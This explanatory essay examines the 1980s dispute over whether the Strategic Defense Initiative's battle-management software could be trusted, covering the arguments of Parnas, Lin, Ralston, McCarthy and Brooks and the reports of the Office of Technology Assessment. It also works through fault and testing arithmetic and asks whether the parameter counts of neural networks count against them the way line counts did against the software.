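# Program size and parameter counts as arguments against trusting software and neural networks

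## What was battle-management software, and what is a neural network made of?

People who distrust a computer program often point to its size. The best-known case comes from the 1980s, when the United States was planning a defence against Soviet nuclear missiles. Its battle-management software would have reached millions of lines, and computer scientists disputed whether anyone could trust it to work the first time it was needed in a war. Neural networks, the technology behind current AI models, are even larger by one measure, since a big one contains hundreds of billions of numbers. People write almost none of these numbers by hand; a fairly short program sets them by processing a large body of data. The 1980s argument therefore does not automatically apply to neural networks.

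### What Reagan asked for

On 23 March 1983, in a televised speech, President Ronald Reagan asked the country's scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". This led to a research programme called the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), nicknamed Star Wars, and in 1984 the Department of Defense set up the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization to run it. Planners imagined that satellites would detect missile launches, weapons in orbit and on the ground would destroy missiles and warheads in flight, and computers would connect the satellites to the weapons. Battle-management software was the name for the programs that would track the missiles, assign weapons to them and coordinate the whole defence.

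A Soviet missile needed about 30 minutes to reach its target in the United States, according to Adams's *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis of June 1990. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions, estimated in *SDI* (1988) that the defence might have had under 60 seconds to detect, track, aim and fire at the first missiles to clear the atmosphere, while their rockets were still burning. The surviving missiles would then have released warheads and decoys, and for the long middle part of the flight the software might have had to account for a million objects, only thousands of them real warheads. Interceptors on the ground would have had one last chance to hit whatever got through as it re-entered the atmosphere over the United States.

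In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, the software engineer David Parnas (1985) listed what battle-management software would have to do. It would have to warn of an attack, find out where the attack came from and what it was aimed at, and compute the missiles' trajectories. It would also have to divide the targets among sensors and weapons, tell decoys from warheads, steer individual weapons, and judge whether each shot had destroyed its target.

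People would have taken almost no part in the battle. The Office of Technology Assessment expected them, at most, to authorise the first release of weapons and to switch the system to a fallback strategy prepared in advance. Every sensor and interceptor would also have contained computers, but most of the dispute concerned the battle-management programs. This was because, as the office explained, other types of component might compensate if the software in one type failed, but nothing could compensate for a catastrophic failure of the software that coordinated them.

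### The panels and the dispute

The first official group to study the problem was a Defense Department team under James Fletcher, whose October 1983 report devoted a volume to battle management and communications. Its panel estimated that transmitting a file of 30,000 tracked objects at 200 bits each would need a link of about ten million bits per second, which existing technology could supply. The panel was much more worried about the software, which it said would be far harder to specify, write, test and maintain than any software project yet completed, civil or military.

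Doubts were sharper outside government. In February 1985, Herbert Lin circulated a draft titled "Military software and BMD; an insoluble problem?" (BMD stands for ballistic missile defence). Later that year he replaced it with *Software for ballistic missile defense* (1985), leaving the question out of the title.

By then the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization had convened a Panel on Computing in Support of Battle Management, which was chaired by Danny Cohen and became known as the Eastport Study Group. Parnas, a member, had done software engineering research for more than 20 years, including over eight on software for military aircraft, and he stressed that he had never objected to defence work as such. On 28 June 1985 he resigned from the panel, enclosing with his letter eight short essays arguing that nobody would ever have good grounds for confidence in the software. *American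 Scientist* published them that autumn, and *Communications of the ACM*, a leading computing journal, reprinted them in December.

The rest of the panel reached a different conclusion in its 1985 report. It agreed that software was the hardest part of the problem, and it criticized the habit of designing the weapons first and writing the software to fit them afterwards. But it thought the task was manageable if the designers gave up tight coordination between the parts of the system. Groups of satellites would fight largely on their own information, and some would waste shots on the same target. The panel estimated that this would require about 20 per cent more interceptors in orbit for the phase when the rockets were still burning, though the Office of Technology Assessment noted that the analysis behind the estimate was not available.

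Part of the disagreement was about the goal. Parnas judged the software against Reagan's goal of making nuclear weapons obsolete, which a defence can hardly meet if it fails even once. According to Adams, Cohen counted any progress towards missile defence as a major accomplishment. The organisation running the programme later settled on three phases of deployment, the first of which aimed only to make Soviet planners less sure how an attack would turn out.

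Congress meanwhile asked the Office of Technology Assessment to study, among other things, whether the software was feasible. The office held a workshop of software specialists in January 1987, delivered a classified report that August and published an open version in May 1988. Parnas sat on the study's advisory panel, as did Victor Vyssotsky, who had been responsible for the software of an earlier American missile defence. The Clinton administration ended SDI in 1993 and turned the organisation towards defence against shorter-range missiles. Nobody had built the full system, so the disagreement about its software was never tested in a war or exercise.

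### How large the software would have been

Programmers write source code in languages such as Fortran or Ada, and a line of code is one line of that text. A compiler translates the text into machine instructions, the elementary steps that a computer can execute. One line may become many instructions or only a few. Writers in the 1980s measured program size in both lines and instructions and did not always distinguish between them, so the figures below are only roughly comparable.

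An earlier system, Safeguard, which the United States operated at a single base from 1975 to 1976, also had to find and track incoming warheads and guide missiles to them. *SAFEGUARD Data-Processing System* (Brown, Fabisch and Rifenberg, 1975) describes a project that involved thousands of people and produced "millions of lines of code".

| Software | Size | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard missile defence | millions of lines | Brown and colleagues, 1975 |
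| Aegis, the Navy's ship combat system | about 2 million instructions | Office of Technology Assessment, 1988 |
| SDI, as the Fletcher study saw it in 1983 | about 10 million lines | Adams, 1990 |
| SDI, first deployment, as its own organisation saw it in 1987 | 5 million lines in space, 3 million on the ground | Office of Technology Assessment, 1988 |
| SDI, later deployment, same forecast | 5 to 10 million lines in space, 5 million on the ground | Office of Technology Assessment, 1988 |
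| SDI, as unnamed analysts saw it | more than 40 million lines | Adams, 1990 |

These figures are not equally reliable. The ten million comes from the Fletcher study, but in the 1985 debate people also quoted that study as saying 6 to 10 million instructions, so ten million may be the top of a range. The programme's own 1987 forecast comes to 8 million lines for the first deployment and 10 to 15 million for the later one, if the space and ground parts can be added together. The 40 million has the weakest source, since Adams credits it only to "some analyst".

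The Office of Technology Assessment found that even specialists' estimates of the size of the battle-management software ranged from 2 to 30 times that of the largest existing systems. It put the larger military programs of the day at up to 3 million lines, which makes the range 6 to 90 million lines. Barry Boehm, who had devised the most popular method of estimating software costs, told the office that the estimates he knew could easily be off by a factor of three. This uncertainty was unsurprising because there was no design to measure. In 1988 the office could still find no clear statement of what the software was required to do.

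The office also did not think that a line count, even an exact one, measures how hard a program is. The count depends on the language, the computer and the programmer's skill, and a short program can be far more complex than a long one. In one of the office's examples, the software that ran the electronics of the Navy's A-7E attack aircraft had no more than 32,000 instructions, yet changing it to support one new missile cost about 8 million dollars, or about 250 dollars for every instruction in the program.

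### Faults, failures and trust

The Office of Technology Assessment defined a failure as incorrect performance by a program while it is running. The cause lies in the instructions, where a programmer did not foresee some situation, misunderstood the problem, or understood it but wrote the solution down wrongly. The office called the resulting defect an error, and others called it a bug. "Fault" is clearer, because "error" can also mean the wrong behaviour that the defect causes. A fault may sit in a program for years and cause a failure only when a particular input arrives. A mechanic can repair a worn machine by replacing the broken part with an identical one, but an identical copy of a faulty program will fail again under the same conditions.

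Critics and supporters of SDI agreed that the software would contain faults but disagreed about whether it would fail catastrophically. The office defined catastrophic failure as a fall in performance to 10 per cent or less of what the designers expected. A system built to stop 10,000 warheads would have failed catastrophically if it stopped only 1,000. The office admitted that the 10 per cent threshold was arbitrary.

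The office adopted a definition of trustworthiness as confidence that the probability of a catastrophic flaw is acceptably low. For example, the chance of such a flaw surviving the tests might be put below 1 in 1,000. A trustworthy program can therefore still have faults, and a program with no serious faults is not trustworthy unless someone has good reason to believe it has none. The definition was new in 1988, and the office knew of no published data to support it as a measure. To apply it, testers would also have to know what inputs to expect and be able to recognise a catastrophic result, which for missile defence means knowing a good deal in advance about the enemy's attack.

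### What a parameter is

A neural network turns an input into an output by a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by and adds are its parameters, or weights, which are arranged in layers. In a layer that receives 1,000 numbers and passes on 1,000, each output has its own 1,000 weights and a constant. The network computes the output by multiplying each input by its weight, summing the results and adding the constant. The layer therefore has 1,000 × 1,000 weights and 1,000 constants, or 1,001,000 parameters. The network then applies a simple fixed function, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, and passes the results to the next layer. Changing the two 1,000s in the source code to 10,000s gives the layer about 100 million parameters without adding a line of code.

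Training code is the program that finds values for the network's parameters. It usually starts with random values. It runs examples from the training data through the network and computes a loss, a single number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. Then it calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, and moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. A parameter *w* becomes *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the loss and *η* is a small step size that people choose.

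A network with one parameter, *w*, can show how this works. It predicts *y* as *w* times *x*, its only training example is *x* = 2 with *y* = 6, and *w* starts at 1. The prediction is 2, and the loss, the squared error, is 16. The slope of the loss with respect to *w* is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16. With a step size of 0.05, *w* rises by 0.8 to 1.8, and the prediction improves to 3.6. The next step takes *w* to 2.28, and further steps bring it as close to 3 as we like. The 3 comes from the example rather than the code, so if *y* had been 10, the same code would have brought *w* close to 5.

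A language model is trained on text, and the loss is high when the network gave a low probability to the word, or piece of a word, that came next. The updating rule is the one above, with refinements, applied to billions of parameters at once.

Outsiders can check the size of open-weight models, whose developers publish the finished parameters for anyone to download. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released that December, has 671 billion, and Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has about a trillion. Here too, the count depends on whether one includes every parameter or only those used on any one piece of text. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion at a time, and Kimi K2 uses 32 billion.

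Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, 100,000 times the ten million lines of code SDI would have needed. If a parameter were equivalent to a line of code, the critics of the 1980s would have had a far stronger case against Kimi K2 than against SDI. But programmers would have had to write SDI's ten million lines and could have made a mistake in any of them, whereas a comparatively short program set Kimi K2's parameters from data. This leaves open whether the parameters are a reason to distrust a network, as the lines of code were for the missile defence, or whether only the lines of the short program are.

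## How did critics argue from millions of lines to software nobody could trust?

Before anyone can say whether billions of parameters count against a network as millions of lines counted against SDI, it helps to know how the critics got from the line count to their verdict. They made the case in pieces, mostly in 1985, in magazine articles, letters and interviews. Jon Jacky, in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, a collection of his writings from those years, believes that his June 1985 article in *The Atlantic* was the first in a popular publication to explain that software would be a serious problem for the programme. Others followed within weeks. Put together, the critics' claims form an argument with five premises:

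1. A large program contains faults, and a larger one contains more.
2. Testing finds only some of them.
3. Repairs introduce new faults.
4. A single fault can be enough to make the defence fail.
5. The first full test of the software would be a real attack.

The critics concluded that nobody could trust the software, and some, including the computer scientist Anthony Ralston, also predicted that it would fail. When *Science* covered Parnas's resignation on 26 July 1985, it quoted Ralston's view that software problems alone would "doom it to failure". He saw no prospect, in any foreseeable future, of anyone writing 10 million, 100 million or "anything approaching this number of correct lines of code". The Stanford computer scientist John McCarthy copied the remark into *Statement on SDI* (1985), a reply he drafted less than two weeks later.

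In *Star Wars*, an essay on the duties of computer scientists, Ralston (1988) quoted an April 1985 article from *Science* in which a reporter wrote that SDI might need as many as 100 million lines of "error-free" code. The reporter had also spoken to Edward Wegman of the Office of Naval Research, one of the programme's main research reviewers. Wegman said, only partly in jest, that nobody wanted "a few lines of bad code" to set off a nuclear weapon by mistake or make something miss its target.

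### Why faults would survive

The following year, Ware Myers, a contributing editor of the journal *Computer*, published the article *Can Software for the Strategic Defense Initiative ever be Error-Free?* (1986). According to Adams's summary, Myers argued that people introduce faults at every stage of a project, when they formulate the requirements, write the specifications, design the program and write the code. Design reviews and tests are spot checks of this work, and Myers thought the history of large projects showed that they never catch every fault.

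Supporters of SDI did not dispute this. In a passage that the Office of Technology Assessment quoted, the Eastport panel wrote that the software would contain errors simply "because of its inevitable large size".

McCarthy objected to Ralston's stronger claim. He wrote that no principle of computer science rules out 10 million or 100 million correct lines, and that some very large projects had succeeded, such as AT&T's program for switching telephone calls, which had close to 50 million lines. He was right that no theorem rules out correct programs of that size. But a telephone program can work well even if some of its lines are wrong, so AT&T's success does little to show that large programs can be free of faults. It does count against Ralston's assumption that a program must be free of faults to be any use.

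The limits of testing are easier to demonstrate, because they appear even in tiny programs. The Office of Technology Assessment borrowed an example from the computer scientist John Shore, who considered the program that adds two numbers in an eight-digit calculator. Trying every possible sum at one per second would take about 1.3 billion years. Each number can have 100 million values and can be positive or negative, so there are 200 million × 200 million, or 4 × 10¹⁶, pairs. A computer that ran a billion tests a second would finish in a little over a year, but it would need about 250 million years to test the addition of three numbers.

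Testers therefore choose a small sample of situations and watch how the program behaves in them. As Adams pointed out, some sections of code may never run in any test. Sometimes a needed section does not exist because the programmers never thought of the situation that calls for it. Adams's example is a Soviet missile heading for a target in East Germany, which the defence would have to distinguish from an attack on the United States. If nobody had considered that case, the program would be wrong even if every line were correct as written. A tester who shared the programmers' assumptions about the battle would be unlikely to test for it.

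The claim about repairs had a well-known source in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), where Frederick Brooks, a professor of computer science at the University of North Carolina, wrote that fixing a defect has a 20 to 50 per cent chance of introducing another. In the passage, which the website Software Quotes reproduces, he explained that a fault shows up as a small local failure even when its causes and effects reach far through the program, so someone who repairs only the visible part will often miss the rest. He added that the repairer is seldom the person who wrote the code, and is often a junior programmer or a trainee.

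Adams gives a wider range, 5 to 50 per cent. He seems to have taken it from Herbert Lin's December 1985 article in Scientific American, *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense*. The magazine introduced the article with the warning that reliable software for such a defence "may be impossible". In the same passage of his thesis, Adams puts debugging at almost 70 per cent of a software project's lifetime cost. He adds that faults in real-time software, which has to keep up with events outside the computer, are hard to reproduce, so their causes are hard to find.

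Citing 1971 work by M. Lehman and L. Belady, the Office of Technology Assessment wrote that a complex program seems to tolerate only so much change. Eventually each change introduces, on average, more errors than it removes, and faster change probably brings that point sooner. Owners of long-lived systems deal with this by rewriting them from scratch. The Navy first built its Naval Tactical Data System in the early 1960s, and programmers had rewritten it at least five times by 1988.

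Brooks himself disagreed with the critics' conclusion. Adams quotes him as seeing "no reason why we could not build" the kind of software SDI required with the engineering methods of the day.

### Why one fault or one battle might be enough

In most machines a small defect has a small effect. A slightly thin beam bends slightly more, so an engineer can allow for defects by making every beam thicker than it needs to be. Software has no such margin. Charles Zraket, president of the MITRE Corporation, a government research contractor, argued that because software is discontinuous, small errors among millions of lines could have a large effect on the whole defence. Adams illustrates the point with Mariner 1, a probe that the United States launched towards Venus in 1962 and had to destroy shortly afterwards. He blames a full stop typed in place of a comma. Accounts differ on which character was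 wrong, but in all of them the error was tiny.

Some critics therefore asked for perfect software. A member of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility wrote in the *Los Angeles Times* (*Weinberger and 'Star Wars'*, 1985) that battle management was "critically dependent upon fully reliable computer software". Mariner 1 shows that one fault can destroy a mission, but not that most faults would. The Navy kept using the Naval Tactical Data System, despite its faults, through all its rewrites.

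Users discover the dangerous faults in most programs by running into them. Critics argued that SDI would never have this opportunity before its first use. In November 1985 a reporter summed up their view in The Christian Science Monitor's *STAR WARS. Will it work?*, writing that nobody could fully test the software without a war, and so nobody ought to trust it. Lin ended an article in *Technology Review* by asking how much confidence the public should have in a system that no one person could understand and that nobody could certify as free of errors or test in operation. Based on the evidence of other large systems, he thought the answer might be "very little".

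Experience with other systems gave him some support. Engineers tested Safeguard by installing a version of its software at the Kwajalein missile range in the Pacific and firing one or two missiles at a time, whereas a Soviet attack might have involved thousands. Software that works under a light load may not work under a heavy one. During an exercise with the World Wide Military Command and Control System, which carried messages to and from American forces, messages moved at a satisfactory rate in routine operation, but performance dropped sharply once more regional centres joined the network. Even the telephone system, McCarthy's example of success, had problems with new equipment. Its designers at AT&T Bell Laboratories told Congress that such equipment "rarely performs reliably" when they first add it to the network, despite rigorous testing.

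McCarthy (1985), in a letter of 31 July, accused the critics of speaking beyond their competence to help the campaign against SDI. A week later, in his *Statement on SDI*, he wrote that for systems too expensive or dangerous to debug in the ordinary way, there were mathematical methods and simulations whose possibilities nobody had fully explored. In 1986 Danny Cohen of the Eastport panel urged the organisation running SDI to make simulation the central component of a National Test Bed, a network of computers and laboratories for trying out designs for the defence. By 1990 the organisation was building the main facility near Colorado Springs.

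Simulation would have tested the software under heavy loads, which Safeguard's engineers could not do by firing missiles. But the simulator's designers would have had to guess at things such as the enemy's decoys and tactics, so even a simulated attack larger than the real one could have differed from it in important ways. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that a simulator is itself largely software, and that showing it resembles the real world may be as hard as showing that the program under test is correct.

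### How many faults would remain

Myers supplied the best-known numbers. Adams reprinted two of Myers's charts for a real-time command system of one million lines, a rough stand-in for one subsystem of SDI. One chart shows the errors expected in each month of the project, and the other shows the running total. Adams puts the "99.9 percent reliability level" at about seven and a half years, when there "would still be over 6,000 cumulative errors".

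That sentence wrongly suggests that 6,000 faults would remain in the finished program. If 6,000 were the last 0.1 per cent, the program would have started with six million faults, or six in every line. A running total also does not fall when programmers fix faults, so it cannot be a count of those that remain. Adams introduces the monthly chart as showing errors "created and later found and fixed".

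The shape of the curve supports the same reading. It is a Rayleigh curve, which climbs quickly to a peak and then tails off. The share of faults still unfound after *t* months is e^(−*t*²/2*s*²), where *s* is the month of the peak. If that share is 0.1 per cent at month 90, then *s* is about 24, and a total of 6,000 faults implies a peak of about 150 a month. That fits the monthly chart, whose scale runs up to 200. On this reading, programmers would have found all but about six of the 6,000 faults by month 90.

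Six thousand faults in a million lines is six per thousand lines. At that density, a program of ten million lines would begin with 60,000 faults, and finding 99.9 per cent of them would leave 60. The table also includes a figure of 20 million lines, an estimate for SDI that Adams took from a 1990 conference.

| Lines of code | Faults in all | Left after finding 95% | Left after finding 99% | Left after finding 99.9% |
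|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 6,000 | 300 | 60 | 6 |
| 10 million | 60,000 | 3,000 | 600 | 60 |
| 20 million | 120,000 | 6,000 | 1,200 | 120 |

The assumption of equal density is only a convenience, and it would need support from measurements of real programs. Myers also reported that some scientists and engineers doubted that anyone knew how to count errors properly.

Faulty repairs add to the work. If each repair introduces a new fault with probability *p*, then repairing *N* faults creates *pN* new ones, repairing those creates *p*²*N* more, and so on, for a total of *N*/(1 − *p*) repairs. For 60,000 faults, that means about 63,000 repairs if *p* is 5 per cent, 75,000 if it is 20 per cent and 120,000 if it is 50 per cent, the highest reported figure. The work would go on forever only if repairs introduced, on average, at least one new fault each, which is the point of no return that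 the Office of Technology Assessment described.

Bad repairs do more damage when testing is also incomplete. Suppose each round of testing finds nine-tenths of the remaining faults. With perfect repairs, three rounds would reduce 60,000 faults to 60. If 5 per cent of repairs add a fault, three rounds leave about 180. If half of repairs do, three rounds leave about 10,000, and the programmers need twelve rounds to get down to 60. Real projects would probably do worse, because testers find the easy faults first and each later round finds a smaller share.

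### The chance that every line is right

Ralston's remark was about correct lines, and a formula shows why he was so pessimistic. If each line has a probability *q* of being wrong, independently of the others, then the chance that all *N* lines are right is (1 − *q*)^*N*. When *q* is small, this is very close to e^(−*qN*), where *qN* is the expected number of wrong lines.

If careful programmers wrote ten million lines and only one line in a million was still wrong after all their testing, the program would be expected to contain ten wrong lines, and the chance of it having none would be about 1 in 22,000. For an even chance of a perfect program, the error rate would have to fall to about one wrong line in 14 million. Myers's density is still six faults per million lines after 99.9 per cent of the faults have been removed. At that rate, the chance that ten million lines contain no fault is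 e^(−60), or about 1 in 10²⁶.

These probabilities are so small largely because the formula assumes that errors occur independently. Adams, citing Myers, reports that faulty requirements and design flaws cause about 80 per cent of the errors found in large real-time systems. One such mistake can make many lines wrong at once. If wrong lines come in groups of ten, a program with ten wrong lines on average has only one group on average, and its chance of having none rises from 0.00005 to about 0.37. The formula also doesn't cover the missing East German case, where no line is wrong. It is a good argument that very long programs will not be perfect, but its exact figures are unreliable.

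### From a surviving fault to a failed defence

Suppose the critics were right so far and 60 faults remained in the software on the day of the attack. Whether the defence would fail depends on what kind of faults they were. If each fault independently had a chance *c* of causing a catastrophic failure in that battle, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − (1 − *c*)^60.

| Chance that a given fault is catastrophic | Chance that at least one of 60 is |
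|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 45% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6% |
| 1 in 60,000 | 0.1% |

Every row has the same number of faults, yet the risk that the defence fails drops from near certainty to 1 in 1,000, the level that the Office of Technology Assessment used to illustrate trustworthiness. So a remaining fault does not mean that the software will fail catastrophically. Ralston's prediction of doom also depended on where the faults lie, whether the attack would reach them, and how far a failure would spread, none of which can be learned from a line count. Halpern, a programmer with nearly fifty years' experience who answered the critics in *The New Atlantis*, admitted that software is buggy but still called the software case against missile defence "ultimately flawed".

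Supporters of SDI tried to show that *c* could be small. Solomon Buchsbaum of AT&T Bell Laboratories wanted to ask whether the whole system could withstand software errors, as the telephone network does, rather than whether the software would be free of them. The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization told Congress in June 1987 that in a loosely coordinated design, a failure on one platform would not affect the rest of the system. Myers's article described another technique, in which two teams write separate programs from the same requirements and compare them, so that one team's mistake shows up as a disagreement.

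None of these measures fully solves the problem. If every satellite carries a copy of the same program, the same unforeseen input can make all of them fail together, even if they are only loosely connected. Two teams working from the same mistaken requirement will probably arrive at the same wrong answer, and most faults begin in requirements and design. The space shuttle had four identical computers that voted on critical calculations and a fifth, running a different program, in reserve, but this arrangement still failed during an early launch attempt.

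With such arguments on both sides, nobody in the 1980s could say whether *c* was nearer to 1 in 10 or 1 in 60,000. That uncertainty is a problem for Ralston's prediction, but it supports Lin's conclusion that nobody should trust the software, which required only that nobody could show before the war that the surviving faults were harmless. Lin's argument depends mainly on the premise about first use, because *c* is a fact about a battle that nobody had fought. The premises about size and testing matter too, since there would have been no *c* to estimate if programmers could have found every fault. Repairs that add faults make the work longer and more expensive, but Lin's conclusion doesn't depend on them.

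A payroll program with ten million lines, the same as the missile defence software, might also have 60 faults left in it. The company would find the serious ones over the first few pay days, correct the wrong payments and fix the program. After a few years, it would have good evidence of how often the program failed and how badly.

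## Did the strongest critics rest their case on size?

"Software systems become trustworthy after real use, not before," Parnas wrote in a letter that the journal *Computer* printed in February 1987, three months after Myers's article. The Office of Technology Assessment quoted the letter in its account of the dispute. Parnas called error statistics "excellent diversions" that did not matter, because a program with few errors may still fail to do its job. He said that the software would not work acceptably the first time its customers used it, and that no one could be confident of having found the last serious error before then.

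Parnas, the best-known critic of the SDI software, dismissed the kind of count that other critics had relied on. The office agreed with him that error rates were not the real issue. It pointed out that people who judge software by its errors per thousand lines assume that errors are easy to count and that a program with more errors behaves worse. It also took its definition of trustworthiness from a 1986 lecture by Parnas.

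Parnas thought size made software harder to write. But his main argument was about how programs differ from other things engineers build, and how a missile battle would differ from the conditions in which programs normally run.

### Continuity, repetition and states

In the first of his 1985 essays, Parnas asked why people expect most engineering products to work when they are new but expect a new program to have bugs. Part of his answer was that traditional engineers mostly build analogue systems, in which a quantity such as a voltage can take any value within a broad range. Continuous functions describe these systems, so a small change in the input causes only a small change in the output, and there are "no hidden surprises". Engineers can calculate how such a system will behave, and they need tests mainly to check that every part stays within its normal range.

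A digital system jumps between separate states. Suppose a program fires at any object moving faster than 6 kilometres a second. It will ignore an object at 5.999 and fire at one at 6.001, so a tester who tries only slow objects will not find out how it responds to fast ones.

Computer hardware is digital too, but people trust it, and Parnas attributed this to its repetitive structure. Makers build a computer from many copies of a few small circuits, and they can test each kind of circuit in every state. A memory with a million cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, has 2^1,000,000 states, a number with more than 300,000 digits. Engineers test only the design of one cell, which has two states, and the regular wiring that connects the cells. Parnas wrote that the design errors they find in hardware are usually in the parts that do not repeat.

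Programs have little repetition of this sort, because a programmer who needs an operation in ten places can write it once and refer to it ten times. If a program's behaviour depends on 50 yes-or-no conditions, there are 2^50 combinations, or about 10^15, and any of them might make the program behave unexpectedly. Parnas thought this difference between software and other products was fundamental and that better technology would not remove it.

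Brooks, who thought SDI was feasible, agreed with much of this. In *No Silver Bullet* (1987), which the Office of Technology Assessment quoted, he wrote that software is more complex "for its size" than perhaps anything else people make, because no two of its parts are alike.

Programmers can reduce the problem by dividing a program into modules, each small enough for someone to analyse completely. They can also describe programs with mathematical logic, which does not need continuity. Parnas favoured both methods but thought neither was sufficient. Even in a well-organised program, surprises come from how modules interact, and a program's logical description was often harder to understand than the program itself.

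None of this depends on millions of lines, since fifty conditions fit easily into a few hundred. A program of ten million lines has far more states, but programs have too many states to test them all long before they reach that length.

Taken alone, the argument from size would also rule out trusting a telephone exchange's software, which nobody has tested in every state but people rely on every day. Parnas explained that reliance by calling programming "a trial and error craft". Programmers do not expect to get a program right the first time, and they spend at least as long testing and correcting it as they spent writing it. Managers release it once the rate of new errors has dropped to a level they can accept. Users find more errors and learn to avoid them until the next version arrives. Trust comes from this process, which SDI's software could not have gone through.

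### Six features of the battle

Parnas's second essay described six features of the battle-management task and drew a conclusion from each.

| Feature of the task | What Parnas concluded |
|---|---|
| Nobody could know before the battle how the enemy's missiles and decoys would behave | Programmers would have to make assumptions that the enemy could upset on the day, so the software would probably contain subtle but fatal errors |
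| Nobody could predict which computers, sensors, weapons and links an attack would leave working | The known ways of making software fail gently would not help |
| Nobody could test the system under realistic conditions | No knowledgeable person would have much faith in it |
| The battle would leave almost no time for people to intervene, and none for them to change the program | Programmers could not make the repairs that normally turn new software into reliable software |
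| The computers would have strict deadlines, but nobody could predict even the heaviest load | Nobody could be confident that the software would meet the deadlines |
| The system would join many kinds of sensor and weapon, most with large programs of their own that different teams could change separately | The project would be larger than any before it, and difficulty grows with size |

With the second of these conclusions, Parnas answered the supporters who wanted software that could keep working despite failures. He had seen such designs succeed only when designers could predict the likely failures from past experience, failures were rare and independent of one another, the system had spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm. He thought that battle management would meet none of these conditions.

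His remarks on testing came from his work on military aircraft. Even a minor change to an aircraft's software led to extensive ground tests and then flights that closely imitated combat, and bugs still appeared in battle. Programmers fixed them on the spot. The Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter, and visitors could find debugging notes on the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam.

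Parnas concluded that these features would make the software more difficult than earlier systems "independent of size". Even if someone had found a way to write the battle-management software in 30,000 lines, about the length of the A-7E's program, only the last row of the table would look much better. The programmers would still have had to guess what the enemy's decoys looked like. An attack would still have destroyed some unpredictable part of the network, and nobody could have rehearsed the battle or fixed the program during it.

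However, the argument doesn't justify everything Parnas said. In his introduction he wrote that many computer scientists believed such systems "cannot be built", but his points about testing and repair show only that nobody could know whether a finished system would work. The second essay ends with the more careful claim that the builders could never have any confidence that they had succeeded.

### Experience and the telephone network

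Parnas also knew how hard it was to get software right through good methods alone. In 1977 the Naval Research Laboratory and the Naval Weapons Center asked him to rebuild a Navy program using techniques academics recommended. They expected the work to take two to four years, but it was still going on in 1985. He reported that the techniques reduced errors and the need for testing but eliminated neither. They worked best for people who had already built something similar, and nobody had built anything like the SDI battle-management software. He wrote that he could not build it even with all the resources he wanted, and he did not expect 20 more years of research to change that. Nor did he expect artificial intelligence, automatic programming or mathematical proof to make the software reliable. These were expert judgements about the future that nobody could check in 1985.

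The Office of Technology Assessment gave an example of how much it helps to start from an earlier program. NASA needed a program on the ground to work out which way each new unmanned spacecraft was pointing. Such a program typically ran to between 50,000 and 125,000 lines, took about 18 months to write, and had to be ready before launch. Its developers could trust a program this long before its first use because they started from the one for an earlier spacecraft, reused many parts unchanged, and altered the rest to suit the new sensors.

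Frequent changes of plan can spoil even a much less ambitious project. The combat software for the Navy's first DD 963 destroyer cost less than 1 per cent as much as the ship. A year into the work the buyers added a requirement for active electronic warfare, and a year later they dropped it. On the ship's first voyage its commander reported that the ship could not perform its function because of deficiencies in the software. The office thought the changes were a prime cause, though probably not the only one.

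Buchsbaum told the Senate that ground-based systems had already demonstrated most, if not all, of the essential attributes of SDI's battle management. He named the public telephone network as the most relevant of these systems. The office responded by listing seven characteristics of dependable systems and checking SDI, Safeguard and the telephone network against them.

| What the office looked for | Telephone network | Safeguard | SDI |
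|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy use, including misuse | yes | no | no |
| Surroundings that engineers can predict | yes | no | no |
| Failures that cost little | yes | no | no |
| Requirements that seldom change | yes | yes | no |
| Earlier systems that engineers understood well | yes | yes | no |
| A simple design | yes | uncertain | unknown |
| An orderly development process | yes | yes | unknown |

The reasons listed for the telephone network's success do not include its size. Engineers had about a century of experience with the network, and each new switching system was a small change from the last. If a new one did not work, they could put the old one back while they repaired it. When an exchange failed, they could route calls around it. They could also measure the traffic and compare it with their predictions, and the network was not under nuclear attack.

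The list is a set of judgements, and the office did not say how many of the characteristics a system needs. One case in its report fits poorly with Parnas's rule about real use. The Navy's Aegis system, a large program, had operated only in simulations and tests, yet the Navy considered it dependable enough for active service. The office added that the system's success was not yet certain, and that its developers had not faced all of SDI's difficulties at once.

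McCarthy tried to answer the critics on both size and testing. He argued that no principle of computer science limits the size of a reliable program. This was a fair answer to Ralston, but Parnas had not claimed that such a principle existed.

In *Computing for SDI*, a file of notes and drafts from late July, McCarthy (1985) called it a mistake to think that only a nuclear war could test the SDI software, since engineers could simulate conditions worse than any they expected. His best evidence was again AT&T's switching program, which he said had worked when the company turned it on, although nobody had tested it from end to end.

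This would have been a strong reply to Parnas if McCarthy had given a source for it. His account is hard to reconcile with the Bell Laboratories designers' letter to Congress, which also put the initial rate at about one error per thousand lines. McCarthy was not careful about the program's size either. The July file describes it as about as long as the ten million instructions expected for SDI, while the *Statement on SDI* of 7 August gives it close to 50 million lines.

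By December 1985 he had a different argument. In a new draft of the *Statement on SDI*, he said that hardware had caused far more failures in the space programme than software had, and he reasoned that SDI could therefore spend extra money and time on software. He admitted that he had not done the survey this would require and was relying on newspaper reports. Even if he was right, the comparison has limited force, because spacecraft engineers can predict flight conditions much better than anyone could have predicted a Soviet attack.

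Brooks told a Senate subcommittee that existing methods were good enough. His testimony is harder to set aside because he had written one of the best-known books on large software projects. He was not counting on a breakthrough, since *No Silver Bullet* argues that none was likely. But in *The Mythical Man-Month* he had advised anyone building a new kind of system to plan to throw the first version away, because it would be barely usable. The office quoted this passage as a warning against expecting an adequate missile defence on the first try. Brooks did not contradict himself, because engineers could have discarded a bad first version in peacetime. But before a war they would have had only simulations and limited tests to find out whether it was bad.

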